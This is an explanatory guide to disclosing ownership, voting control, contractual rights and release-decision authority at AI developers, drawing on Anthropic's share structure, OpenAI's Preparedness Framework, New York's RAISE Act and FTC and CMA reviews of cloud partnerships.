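# Disclosure of who controls release and safety decisions at AI developers with investors or parent companies

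## What has to be disclosed: owners, votes, contract rights and release decisions

AI developers train models and decide when they are safe enough for other people to use. Most large developers have outside investors, and some belong to a bigger company. A disclosure of control states publicly who can make, block or reverse these safety decisions, and what ties those people have to the investors or parent company. Developers seldom publish all of this in one document. The information is spread across stock-market filings, safety policies, press reports, and contracts that outsiders may never see.

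Disclosure centres on release decisions, which are choices to make a model available outside the company, widen access to it, or delay or withdraw it. An affiliated decision-maker is someone who has a say in such a decision and also works for an investor or parent company, owes a board seat to one, or holds a large financial interest in one. The term does not imply wrongdoing, only a tie that a reader would want to know about.

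### Four kinds of hold on a company

The words "own" and "control" can mean at least four different things. Economic ownership is a claim on the company's profits and on its value if someone buys it. Voting control means having enough votes to elect or remove a majority of directors. Contractual control rights come from agreements rather than votes, and examples include an investor's right to refuse consent, an observer's seat at board meetings, and a joint approval committee such as the safety board that Microsoft and OpenAI set up. Decision authority is the power to make, block or reverse a release decision, not just advise on it.

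Ownership, votes, contract rights and release decisions can each belong to a different party, as the invented company Larkspur AI shows. Larkspur has 100 shares. A pension fund holds 60 shares with no votes, the founder holds 8 with ten votes each, and staff and early backers hold the other 32 with one vote each. The fund has a claim on 60% of the profits but no say in who runs the company, while the founder has 8% of the economic interest and 71% of the votes (80 of 112). A cloud company that rents computers to Larkspur owns no shares, but under its contract Larkspur needs its consent before offering a model through any rival cloud. The chief product officer, who has a salary and no stock, decides whether to release a new model.

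Suppose the last safety test before launch gives a worrying result. The fund can only complain or sell its shares. The founder can replace the directors, who can replace the chief executive, who can overrule the product officer, but that takes weeks. The cloud company can only keep the model off its rivals' servers. Only the product officer can stop the launch that night. A list of large shareholders would include neither the product officer nor the cloud company.

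Real structures come close to this. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a company makes before it sells shares to the American public, describes a share with no economic rights that gives the company's seven co-founders 50.1% of the general vote, and a trust that elects most of the board. Even the trust has only indirect influence over release decisions. It can elect and remove directors, but according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, that power does not let it dismiss the chief executive directly.

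### From test results to launch

Typically, staff evaluate the model, an internal group gives advice, an executive decides whether to release it, the board or one of its committees reviews the decision, and then the model launches. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, has an appendix that describes who does what. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 still refers readers to the appendix.

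The evaluations measure how much the model could help someone do harm, such as by making biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks, and how well the safeguards work. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then reads the results. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the group as a team of internal safety leaders who can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections. Company leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group cannot delay a decision, or "filibuster", as OpenAI puts it. The chief executive or a designee decides whether to go ahead and accepts any remaining risk.

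The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it. The board has had that power since December 2023, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) reports that it extends to models the leadership has already deemed safe. Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the committee has also had a veto over safety decisions, according to Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026). However, the appendix does not make board review a condition of launch. OpenAI committed in its *Update on safety and security practices* that the leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, so the directors hear about the results from the people whose decision they would be reviewing.

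An investor or a parent company can enter at any of the five steps, in a different way each time.

| Step | Ways in for an investor or parent |
| --- | --- |
| Evaluation | Sets the budget or a launch date, and so the weeks left for testing; employs the testers; owns the computers they use |
| Advice | Picks the members, or picks the executive who does; lends its own staff |
| Executive decision | Employs the executive, sets the pay, or can get the board to dismiss him or her |
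| Board review | Appoints directors, decides on their reappointment, sends an observer |
| Launch, wider access or withdrawal | Holds a right of consent, or sells the model on its own platform |

The first row is the easiest to miss. If a partner gets a developer to promise in February that it will launch in June, the partner has shaped the testing without taking part in the release decision, and the minutes of that decision may not mention the promise.

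### The kinds of tie

The clearest case is an employee of the parent company. The parent can set this person's pay, move them or dismiss them without a shareholder vote.

A director appointed by an investor is less closely tied to that investor, because directors owe their duties to the company as a whole. The investor's remaining influence is mostly over whether the director is reappointed. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, define accountability to investors as the investors' power to replace someone. The writer of a disclosure can use this as a workable test by asking who could remove each director.

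Nobody can remove a founder who holds super-voting shares, which carry several votes each, without the founder's consent. In this case the founder is the investor, and the company has to disclose the difference between the founder's share of the votes and their financial stake. Larkspur's founder, for example, decides every shareholder vote but bears 8% of any loss.

An executive with a large shareholding may have a financial interest in the share price but no special votes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has both. He held about 245 million ordinary shares at the end of September 2026, according to the prospectus figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which include certain stock options. A one-dollar rise in the share price is therefore worth up to about $245 million to him. He is also one of the seven founders who share the 50.1% vote, so a disclosure that put each person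 in only one category would describe him incorrectly.

A developer's tie to a cloud supplier that is also a shareholder is probably the hardest to see from a share register. TIME reported in 2024 that Amazon and Google had together invested about $6 billion in Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, according to the prospectus figure cited in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Amazon therefore gains from Anthropic's growth through both its shares and what Anthropic pays it for computing. Anthropic describes the holders of its non-voting shares as primarily strategic business partners. Even without a vote, such a partner can have influence, because it may be the company a chief executive least wants to disappoint.

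### Whether the ties do harm

People who worry about these ties think commercial interest may lead a company to release a model sooner. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that a company gains a clear economic advantage from having the best model on the market for longer, while its safety researchers gain confidence from more time spent testing. He called the two "at least theoretically in tension". Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who as OpenAI directors had voted to dismiss its chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, went further and argued that self-regulation would be unenforceable under pressure to make a profit.

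Fried and Reiter list the ways other legal scholars have suggested this pressure could be applied. Venture investors pay in instalments and can press a developer to give safety a lower priority before each payment. Technology partners also have leverage, a valuable founder can block a policy they dislike, and employees who receive shares may come to care more about profit than about the mission. These arguments from incentives give good reason to look for investor influence on launch dates, but they do not document a case in which an investor brought a launch forward.

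The opposing view is that the same incentives may make owners who are answerable for losses more careful than managers who are not. When a model does serious damage, its owners lose customers and share value and face lawsuits, and a rich parent has more to lose than a start-up. Clear control also helps when something goes wrong, because a court or regulator knows whom to pursue if one company plainly owns and runs the lab.

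Fried and Reiter add a warning about the alternative, which is to give power to overseers who answer to no investor. When the consumer-goods group Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that the firm would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. Unilever lost billions in market value in the fight that followed, and in 2022 it gave the licensee what it needed to go on selling in perpetuity. So the directors had hurt the investors and got the reverse of what they wanted. The authors count OpenAI in 2023 as a second case, but they know of only three firms with such overseers, which is very little to generalise from. (Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.)

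Much of the disagreement depends on who would bear the losses. A shareholder can lose only the investment. OpenAI's governance framework covers risks that include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, and most of that harm would fall on other people. Amodei made the same point to TIME when he listed the risks of autonomous models among the "externalities" that markets handle badly. Owners' caution is therefore likely to work better against ordinary product failures than against rare disasters. In both cases, a reader needs to know who the owners are and how much they could lose.

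### Public benefit corporations

Some developers have tried to limit the influence of profit through their legal form. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI became one in October 2025. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the directors of such a company to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit in its charter. A board that delays a model at the stockholders' expense is legally protected if its decision is informed and disinterested, and if some person of sound judgment would approve it.

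In July 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery confirmed that directors of a public benefit corporation need not maximise stockholder value, even when control of the company changes hands, according to the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026). The case concerned a student lender whose board had let two creditors raise their combined stake from 25% to nearly 85%. Israel described the public benefit form to TIME as "a flexibility, not a mandate", and it protects directors who act hastily as well as those who act cautiously.

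Under the statute, a director's shareholding does not by itself create a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would create one in an ordinary corporation. A company can therefore truthfully call its directors "disinterested" while they hold large blocks of its stock. A disclosure that uses the term but omits the holdings gives the reader very little information.

This corporate form also requires the company to give its stockholders, at least every two years, a statement of its public-benefit objectives, the standards it uses to measure them, and how well it has met them. The company has to make the statement public only if its charter or bylaws require it.

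Only stockholders can sue over the balancing duty, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on 18 November, so $2 million was about 24,100 shares. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* puts the company's value at the first day's close at about $1.3 trillion, so 2% would have cost about $26 billion.

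### Who relies on the disclosure

Regulators ask which legal entity is responsible for a release, and who runs it. OpenAI names OpenAI OpCo LLC as responsible for compliance with California's frontier AI law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for the European Union's code of practice. The Irish company's board oversees the most serious risks for EU purposes. OpenAI does not say in that passage who owns the Irish company or who appoints its directors, so a regulator would have to ask whether the board could refuse its parent.

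Public investors want to know who may sacrifice their returns. Anthropic warns them that its public purpose could lead it to delay or give up opportunities, NDTV Profit reports. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests the harder test of whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the same filing. Shareholders need the names of the people who decide, whether they may fear too much caution or too little.

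Customers want to know whether a dispute over control could take away a model they have built on. TIME reported that over Thanksgiving 2023, after Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's clients were frantically asking Israel whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic.

Staff need to know whom to tell about a problem and who could overrule that person. OpenAI lets employees request a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material, so they can see more of the decision process than outsiders can. Many of them also hold shares, so the disclosure is partly about them.

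The public asks whether anyone could stop a dangerous release, and whether that person would gain from allowing it. People without shares cannot enforce the balancing duty, and Israel told TIME that he knew of no way for the public to sue over it. They have to rely on regulators and on what the developer publishes, either by choice or because the law requires it.

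## Finding out who owns the developer and who elects its board

The first source to check for a developer that sells shares to the American public is EDGAR, the free online database of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A company going public files a registration statement there, usually on Form S-1, and amends it until the sale. The final prospectus gives the price and share structure. Once listed, the company publishes a proxy statement with an updated list of owners before each annual meeting. A private developer files none of these. From 1 January 2027, the largest developers, private or listed, will have to file a statement of ownership with New York State.

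### What the securities filings must show

The SEC's Regulation S-K sets out what these documents must contain. Item 403 requires a table of everyone the company knows to be the beneficial owner of more than 5% of any class of its voting shares, along with the holdings of its directors and top executives. A beneficial owner here is anyone with the power to vote or sell the shares, even if the shares are registered in someone else's name. The footnotes usually name the people behind a fund or holding company.

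Because the table of 5% owners covers voting shares, an investor who holds a tenth of a company entirely in non-voting shares need not appear in it. Amazon and Google are close to this position at Anthropic. Each had a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That was about 9% or more of the company, which was then worth $1.1 trillion. Both hold Class N shares, which carry no general vote. A company can name such holders anyway, but a checker can't count on finding them in the table.

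Item 404 covers a company's dealings with "related persons" and has long applied to dealings above $120,000. Related persons are directors, executives, their close relatives, and the 5% owners from Item 403. A cloud supplier with only non-voting shares can therefore fall outside this item too, however large its contracts, although the company may disclose the contracts in its commitments and risk factors.

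Item 407 requires the company to identify its independent directors and the members of its main committees. "Independent" mostly means independent of management, so a director can own a lot of stock and still qualify. Item 401 partly fills this gap by requiring the company to disclose any arrangement under which someone else selected a director.

Item 407 also requires a company to disclose any exemption it uses from its stock exchange's independence rules. Nasdaq exempts controlled companies, in which a single person, group or company holds more than half the voting power for electing directors. These companies do not need a majority of independent directors or fully independent pay and nominating committees, but they still need an independent audit committee.

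Anthropic is a controlled company because of its Long-Term Benefit Trust's power over the board, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. It uses the resulting exemption from board independence rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors. It does not use the rest of the exemption. Most of the board is independent, as are all members of the audit and compensation committees, Financial Express reports. A reader could not learn any of this from the label "controlled company" alone, or even whether the trust or the founders control the company.

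### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that it raised $81.3 billion from the sale of 980 million shares, about 956 million of them new. The public offering was only about 7% of the shares outstanding. The final prospectus, dated 18 November, is the version to use for the share classes.

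| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | One per share; together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | Only where the law requires | Yes |
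| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Class F share's number of votes adjusts to the votes at stake on the date chosen for each ballot, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus. If the Class A holders have 1,000 votes between them, the Class F share has about 1,004 (1,000 × 50.1 ÷ 49.9), or 50.1% of the total. Selling more Class A shares raises both numbers, so it cannot dilute the founders' majority. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a co-founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the controlling vote.

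Each co-founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority, four of the seven, normally decides how to cast the Class F share. Dario Amodei therefore does not control its 50.1% of the vote by himself. Some decisions need a larger majority. If the founders cannot reach the required majority, the share generally follows the split among the Class A votes, provided enough Class A holders take part. If only six founders remained and they split three to three, the Class A holders would in effect decide. The founders can also vote their own Class A shares as they like, so together they can cast more than 50.1% of the vote.

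This means the trust elects four directors and the Class F share determines who fills the other three board seats. Shortly before the listing, the arrangement was different. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) described two directors elected by common shareholders, one by investors with voting preferred shares, and four by the trust. One of the trust's seats had been empty since May, so its appointees were three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive could break a tie. A checker should therefore count the occupied seats as well as the authorised ones. Mowshowitz also calls one of the trust's seats under the new structure "trickier" than the others. Since four out of seven is a majority of one, the charter's terms for every seat are worth reading.

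### When the founders' votes end, and whether anyone can overrule the trust

The Class F share starts to expire once Founder LLC has had fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. After another 450 days, Libnanews reports, Anthropic takes the share back without paying for it. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the founders' special vote. The employees' Class E shares expire along with Class F.

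Class A holders would then decide general votes and elect the directors the trust does not choose. They still could not replace the board quickly because, according to KSL, it would be divided into three groups of similar size serving three-year terms. The Class T share has no expiry date, so the trust would continue to elect most of the board even after the last founder had gone.

It is harder to establish whether the founders can bypass the trust before that. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Class E is probably how they would do it, because it gives employees votes on special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

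Less than three weeks before Anthropic published the S-1, loops found no such override in the charter then in force. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. loops inferred that any way of dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement. That agreement was not public at the time, and neither was a voting agreement to which the trust appeared to be a party.

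The two accounts need not conflict, since they describe the company before and after it created the new share classes. But "the founders and employees can overrule the trust" is too vague for a disclosure. Their power depends greatly on whether they need a bare majority or three-quarters of the votes, and on whether they can replace the trustees or only reverse one decision. The writer should take the exact majorities, and the matters they apply to, from the charter filed with the prospectus, and then check the trust agreement for any other way to overrule the trust.

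### New York's disclosure statement

Section 1428 of New York's *General Business Law*, part of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, will require large frontier developers to provide ownership information even if they have never sold shares to the public. A large frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

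Subdivision 1 bars such a developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The developer must also have paid its share of the cost of running the scheme, which subdivision 4 divides among the companies.

Subdivision 2 lets the office choose the form and ask for further information. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information reported changes materially. Another section of the Act covers rule-making. Before relying on the statute alone, a filer should check whether the department has issued a form or rule that settles a doubtful point.

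Subdivision 3 lists the minimum contents. Paragraphs (a) and (b) cover the developer's identity, its trading names, its main address and its New York offices, and (d) requires three contacts. The owners come under (c), which has two tests:

- If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately or closely held, the statement must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of the developer. It must also list anyone who owned 5% or more of "such owner or its predecessors" in the preceding five years.
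- If the owner or ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list covers only those who beneficially own 50% or more of the developer. Former owners drop out.

Going public raises the threshold tenfold. The legislature may have assumed that the SEC already collects the names of smaller owners of listed companies. But the SEC's 5% table covers only voting shares, so an investor with 10% of a listed developer in non-voting stock could be missing from both documents.

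Subdivision 5 sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file or to correct false information, plus any assessment it owes. The office must first give notice and hold a hearing. The daily penalty is trivial for a large developer such as Anthropic, whose third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or more than $2,000 a second. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one when a large developer fails to transmit a compliant document that the Act requires. That wording seems broad enough to include the ownership statement, though a developer might argue that section 1428 has its own penalties.

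Subdivision 6 requires the office to publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contacts' details. The office has no duty to publish the owners' names. A member of the public could try requesting the ownership statements under the state's freedom of information law. Reports of safety incidents and of risks from internal use are exempt from that law under the Act, but section 1428 has no matching exemption for ownership statements. The office might still withhold some information on general grounds such as trade secrets.

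### What counts as an "interest"

The Act does not define "interest" or "beneficially own". An interest could mean a share of the profits, a share of the votes, or perhaps the power to appoint directors. The choice makes a big difference at Larkspur AI, the invented developer with 100 shares and 112 votes. Suppose one of its early backers holds five ordinary shares and no other backer or employee holds more than one.

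| Holder | Share of equity | Share of votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pension fund | 60% | 0% |
| Founder | 8% | 71.4% |
| Early backer | 5% | 4.5% |
| Everyone else | 27% | 24.1% |

While Larkspur is private, the 5% list includes the pension fund, the founder and the backer if "interest" means equity, but only the founder if it means votes. If Larkspur listed its existing shares on a stock exchange and nobody's holding changed, the 50% list would include only the pension fund if equity counts and only the founder if votes count. A regulator who received only the fund's name would ask the wrong party about a release.

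There are reasonable arguments for both readings. The Act defines an affiliate by who controls whom, so the legislature knew how to write a control test. It chose a percentage for section 1428 instead, and that choice favours equity. But "beneficially" normally refers to the person with the real power behind a registered name, and federal securities law ties it to the power to vote or sell. It seems safest to give both percentages for each holder and label them, unless the office prescribes something else.

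The percentages also depend on which shares the filer counts. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only outstanding shares, or $1.5 trillion fully diluted, which includes stock options and similar rights. These valuations imply about 13.3 billion and 18.1 billion shares. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares into its own Public Benefit Fund. This is about 6.4% of the smaller total and 4.7% of the larger, so the fund could be on or off a list of 5% holders depending on which total the filer uses.

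### Applying the New York tests to Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic went public six weeks before section 1428 takes effect, so it never had to file the private company's list as an independent private developer. If it had stayed private with roughly the same economic ownership, Amazon and Google would have been on the 5% list under the equity reading. Each of the seven founders has about 1.8% of the shares outstanding, too little to be listed individually. But the Act's definition of a "person" includes a group acting in concert, and the founders together held about 1.7 billion shares at the end of September, or roughly 13%, including some options and other rights. If they count as a group, they would have been on the list too.

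A private Anthropic would also have had to report former owners from the previous five years. These would have included the estate of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, which held roughly 8% and sold in 2024. They would also have included any early backer whose stake had fallen below 5% in that period just because the company issued more shares. New York's statute leaves unclear whether holders of convertible notes, which Anthropic used to raise money, count as owners. A noteholder is a lender until the note turns into stock, but the federal rules count voting shares that someone has the right to acquire within 60 days.

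Now that Anthropic is listed, nobody holds close to 50% of its equity. If "interest" means equity, the company could truthfully file a statement that lists no owners. If it means voting power, the statement would list Founder LLC, with 50.1%, and perhaps the seven founders as a group. The trust elects a majority of the directors but has no economic stake and no general vote, so it would be listed only if the power to elect directors counts as an interest.

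xAI, which develops the Grok models, belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, which went public in June 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Before the offering, SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, held about 41% of its equity and 85.1% of its votes. The offering raised $85.7 billion, including the extra shares sold to meet demand, which was less than 5% of SpaceX's value of about $1.77 trillion. It therefore left Musk with less than half of the equity and more than half of the votes.

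SpaceX would therefore be on xAI's 50% list as its owner, but Musk would be on it only if voting power counts. The law could leave out the person with by far the most power over xAI, even though SpaceX names him in its securities filings.

| Developer and test | If interest means equity | If interest means votes | Not on the list either way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, had it stayed private (5%) | Amazon, Google, the founders as a group, perhaps the Public Benefit Fund | The founders as a group, and any other holder with 5% of the votes | Smaller investors |
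| Anthropic as a listed company (50%) | Nobody | Founder LLC | Amazon, Google |
| xAI under SpaceX (50%) | SpaceX | SpaceX and Musk | Smaller SpaceX shareholders |

Read literally, paragraph (c) applies both tests to xAI. The 5% test applies if the developer *or* its ultimate parent is privately or closely held, and a subsidiary with a single owner is closely held even if that owner's shares trade on Nasdaq. Musk would then be on the 5% list whether equity or votes counted, and xAI would also have to report former 5% owners. The legislature more likely meant a developer with a listed parent to meet only the lighter test, because otherwise almost every subsidiary of a listed company would have to meet both. A cautious filer could still provide both lists with little extra work.

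### Common errors

It is easy to mistake equity for control, and founders' special shares have made this a common risk. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. A disclosure that "Amazon owns about 9% of Anthropic" should also explain what Amazon's shares can vote on. It is also a mistake to call the founders majority owners because they have 50.1% of the general vote.

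Some disclosures name only the immediate parent, as in "Founder LLC holds the controlling share." Readers also need the names of the seven people behind the LLC and the rule by which they decide. The writer should trace ownership up the chain to named people, or to a body such as a trust that has trustees and no owners. Multiplying percentages along the chain gives the economic stake but can badly understate control. Someone with 60% of the votes in a parent that has 60% of the votes in a developer can normally decide the developer's general votes, even though 60% of 60% is 36%.

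The remaining error is relying on a superseded draft. In September, Reuters described a draft of Anthropic's prospectus in a report that The Straits Times ran as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The public S-1 followed on 26 October and an amended version on 2 November. On 10 November, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78, but it ended up selling 980 million at $83.

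The final prospectus will also go out of date. Most earlier shareholders have agreed not to sell for up to 180 days, and the co-founders and anyone with more than 0.5% have agreed not to sell for up to 365 days. However, The Tech Portal reports that about 3.6 billion shares can come onto the market sooner. A disclosure should therefore date every percentage and name the filing it came from.

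## Finding out what rights investors hold by contract

An ownership table leaves out most of the rights an investor can get by contract. Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and early 2023 and never had a director on its board. Yet the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over how OpenAI did business. Outsiders usually have to piece together the terms of such contracts from regulators' decisions, court testimony and the filings of any publicly listed partner.

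### Rights that do not come with shares

Consent rights are easy to confuse in a summary with consultation rights, which only oblige the developer to ask the investor first. A reader can tell them apart by checking whether the developer can go ahead if the investor objects.

A board observer has no vote and can't block a launch, but may learn of a delay long before the public does. An exclusivity clause limits where a developer can buy computing power or sell its models.

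Access to models is the right to use, and often to sell, what the developer builds. It matters for safety because it can allow a second company to release the model. If the cloud supplier of Larkspur AI, the invented developer, received a copy of each new model for its own platform, it could put one online while Larkspur's product officer was still waiting for test results, unless the contract forbade it. One way to prevent this is a joint approval committee, in which people from both companies must agree before either can deploy a model.

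Even a routine consent right can affect safety. OpenAI's charter promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work), OpenAI would stop competing and help it. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs a competitor, asked Sam Altman to protect this "merge-and-assist" promise in the first Microsoft deal. According to a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, Amodei found a provision as the deal was closing that let Microsoft block any merger. By that account, Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman does not remember this.

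A veto over mergers is an ordinary protection for an investor. A disclosure could accurately list it under "customary investor protections", but a reader would not learn that Microsoft could stop OpenAI from keeping the part of a safety promise that involves a merger.

### What the FTC found at OpenAI and Anthropic

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could demand documents that outsiders cannot see. It opened an inquiry in January 2024 under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025). That section lets the FTC order companies to supply information without first accusing them of anything. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), covered the investments of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft in Anthropic and OpenAI. Another law firm, Squire Patton Boggs, notes that the report drew on internal documents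 and so gave more detail than earlier public accounts.

FTC staff found that the cloud companies had obtained significant equity and revenue-sharing rights, billions of dollars in cloud commitments, and, in the FTC's summary, "certain consultation, control, and exclusivity rights". They also thought the partnerships could affect access to computing power and engineers.

The public version of the report is redacted, and the FTC's summary lists the rights for the partnerships as a group. A reader cannot tell from that list whether Amazon, for example, had a control right at Anthropic or only a right to be consulted. The report is good evidence that such rights existed by January 2025, but not that a particular investor could block a particular release. According to its title page, the views are the staff's own, and the report does not assess whether anyone broke the law.

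### The UK's tests of influence and control

The CMA examined a single partnership in more depth. UK merger law recognises three levels of control over a company. The highest is a controlling interest, which normally means a majority of the votes. De facto control is the ability to determine the company's policy without a controlling interest. Material influence is the ability to affect that policy but not determine it, for example by vetoing proposals. A move to a higher level can count as a merger, which the CMA may review if the target has enough UK turnover or the two companies together have a large enough share of a market.

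The CMA looks at votes, board seats and other sources of influence, such as loans and supply contracts. In AI cases it has also considered computing commitments, distribution agreements and the prospect of future collaboration. It asks whether these make the developer so dependent on its partner that the partner can influence or control its commercial policy. There is no clear boundary between influence and control.

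"Policy" here means how a company behaves in its markets, including its strategic direction. The tests cover what a developer sells, to whom and through which cloud, so they overlap with release decisions, but they do not cover who decides that a model is safe.

| Partnership | Decision | Why the CMA could not review it | What it left open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's UK turnover and the companies' combined market share were too small | Whether Amazon had material influence |
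| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not acquired material influence | Whether later deals would change that |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft's material influence had not become de facto control | Whether the partnership harmed competition |

The CMA decided Amazon's case on size. Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed the £70 million threshold then in force, and the companies' combined share of supply did not reach 25%. That result is a poor guide to the position today, because Anthropic's worldwide revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times its revenue in the first half of 2025. In Google's case, the CMA did assess influence, and concluded that Google's non-voting investment and its computing and distribution agreements did not let Google materially influence Anthropic's commercial policy.

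A company could truthfully say that the CMA had declined to treat any of the three partnerships as a merger. In Microsoft's case, a reader might then conclude that the regulator had found little influence, when it had found a lot. Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. By the time of the inquiry, it was too late for the CMA to review how Microsoft gained that influence, so the CMA considered only whether Microsoft had since moved to a higher level of control.

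### How Microsoft's influence worked

Microsoft had few formal governance rights at OpenAI. The 2019 and 2021 agreements let it appoint a director to OpenAI's nonprofit, but it never did, so anyone who looked only at the list of directors would have missed this right. The 2023 agreements dropped it. In December 2023 Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to the nonprofit's board, which it gave up in July 2024.

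Microsoft had more influence over OpenAI through computing power. It was OpenAI's only supplier for years, and the CMA found that this let it put significant pressure on OpenAI. The published decision redacts something Microsoft did that affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. In January 2025 the companies replaced Microsoft's exclusive right to supply new capacity with a right of first refusal. Microsoft remained the only supplier for OpenAI's API, the service through which other firms build on its models.

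Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, with exceptions including AGI, and the contract contained consent provisions. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with another firm whose software competed with a Microsoft product, but the collaboration did not go ahead. OpenAI later made a deal with Apple, which Microsoft seems to have been content to allow.

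OpenAI's account changed during the inquiry. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's position in relation to five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used these potential levers. The decision does not name the inputs. OpenAI was by then preparing a restructuring in which Microsoft's rights were at stake, so it had its own reasons for both accounts. A disclosure that relies on a developer's description of its investor should therefore give the date of that description.

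The CMA did not go as far as finding that Microsoft had de facto control of OpenAI, because OpenAI had acted against Microsoft's interests several times. It had raised money from other investors, won the freedom to buy computing power elsewhere and pursued commercial deals with third parties.

The inquiry began because of Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023. Microsoft learned of the dismissal less than an hour before it became public. It then hired Altman and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, most of whom were threatening to leave. The CMA thought Altman might not have returned without this support, but it considered Microsoft influential rather than the driver of events. Microsoft was also consulted, through Altman, on the new board, though its role was not decisive. Its strongest move, the offer to hire OpenAI's staff, did not depend on any contract right, so even a complete list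 of those rights would not have shown it.

### The joint Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft had a formal part in release decisions through the Deployment Safety Board it shared with OpenAI. In a 2023 account of its safety policies, Microsoft said the board's processes dated from 2021. It also said that models above agreed capability thresholds went to the board for review before their first release, and that GPT-4 had gone through this review.

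The best-known failure came in 2022, when Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval. The users did not know about the test, and OpenAI had reportedly advised against it, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which relays the New Yorker investigation.

Testimony in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission, supports the central claim. The case went to trial in 2026. According to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*, former OpenAI safety researcher Rosie Campbell testified that Microsoft had deployed the model in India before the board evaluated it.

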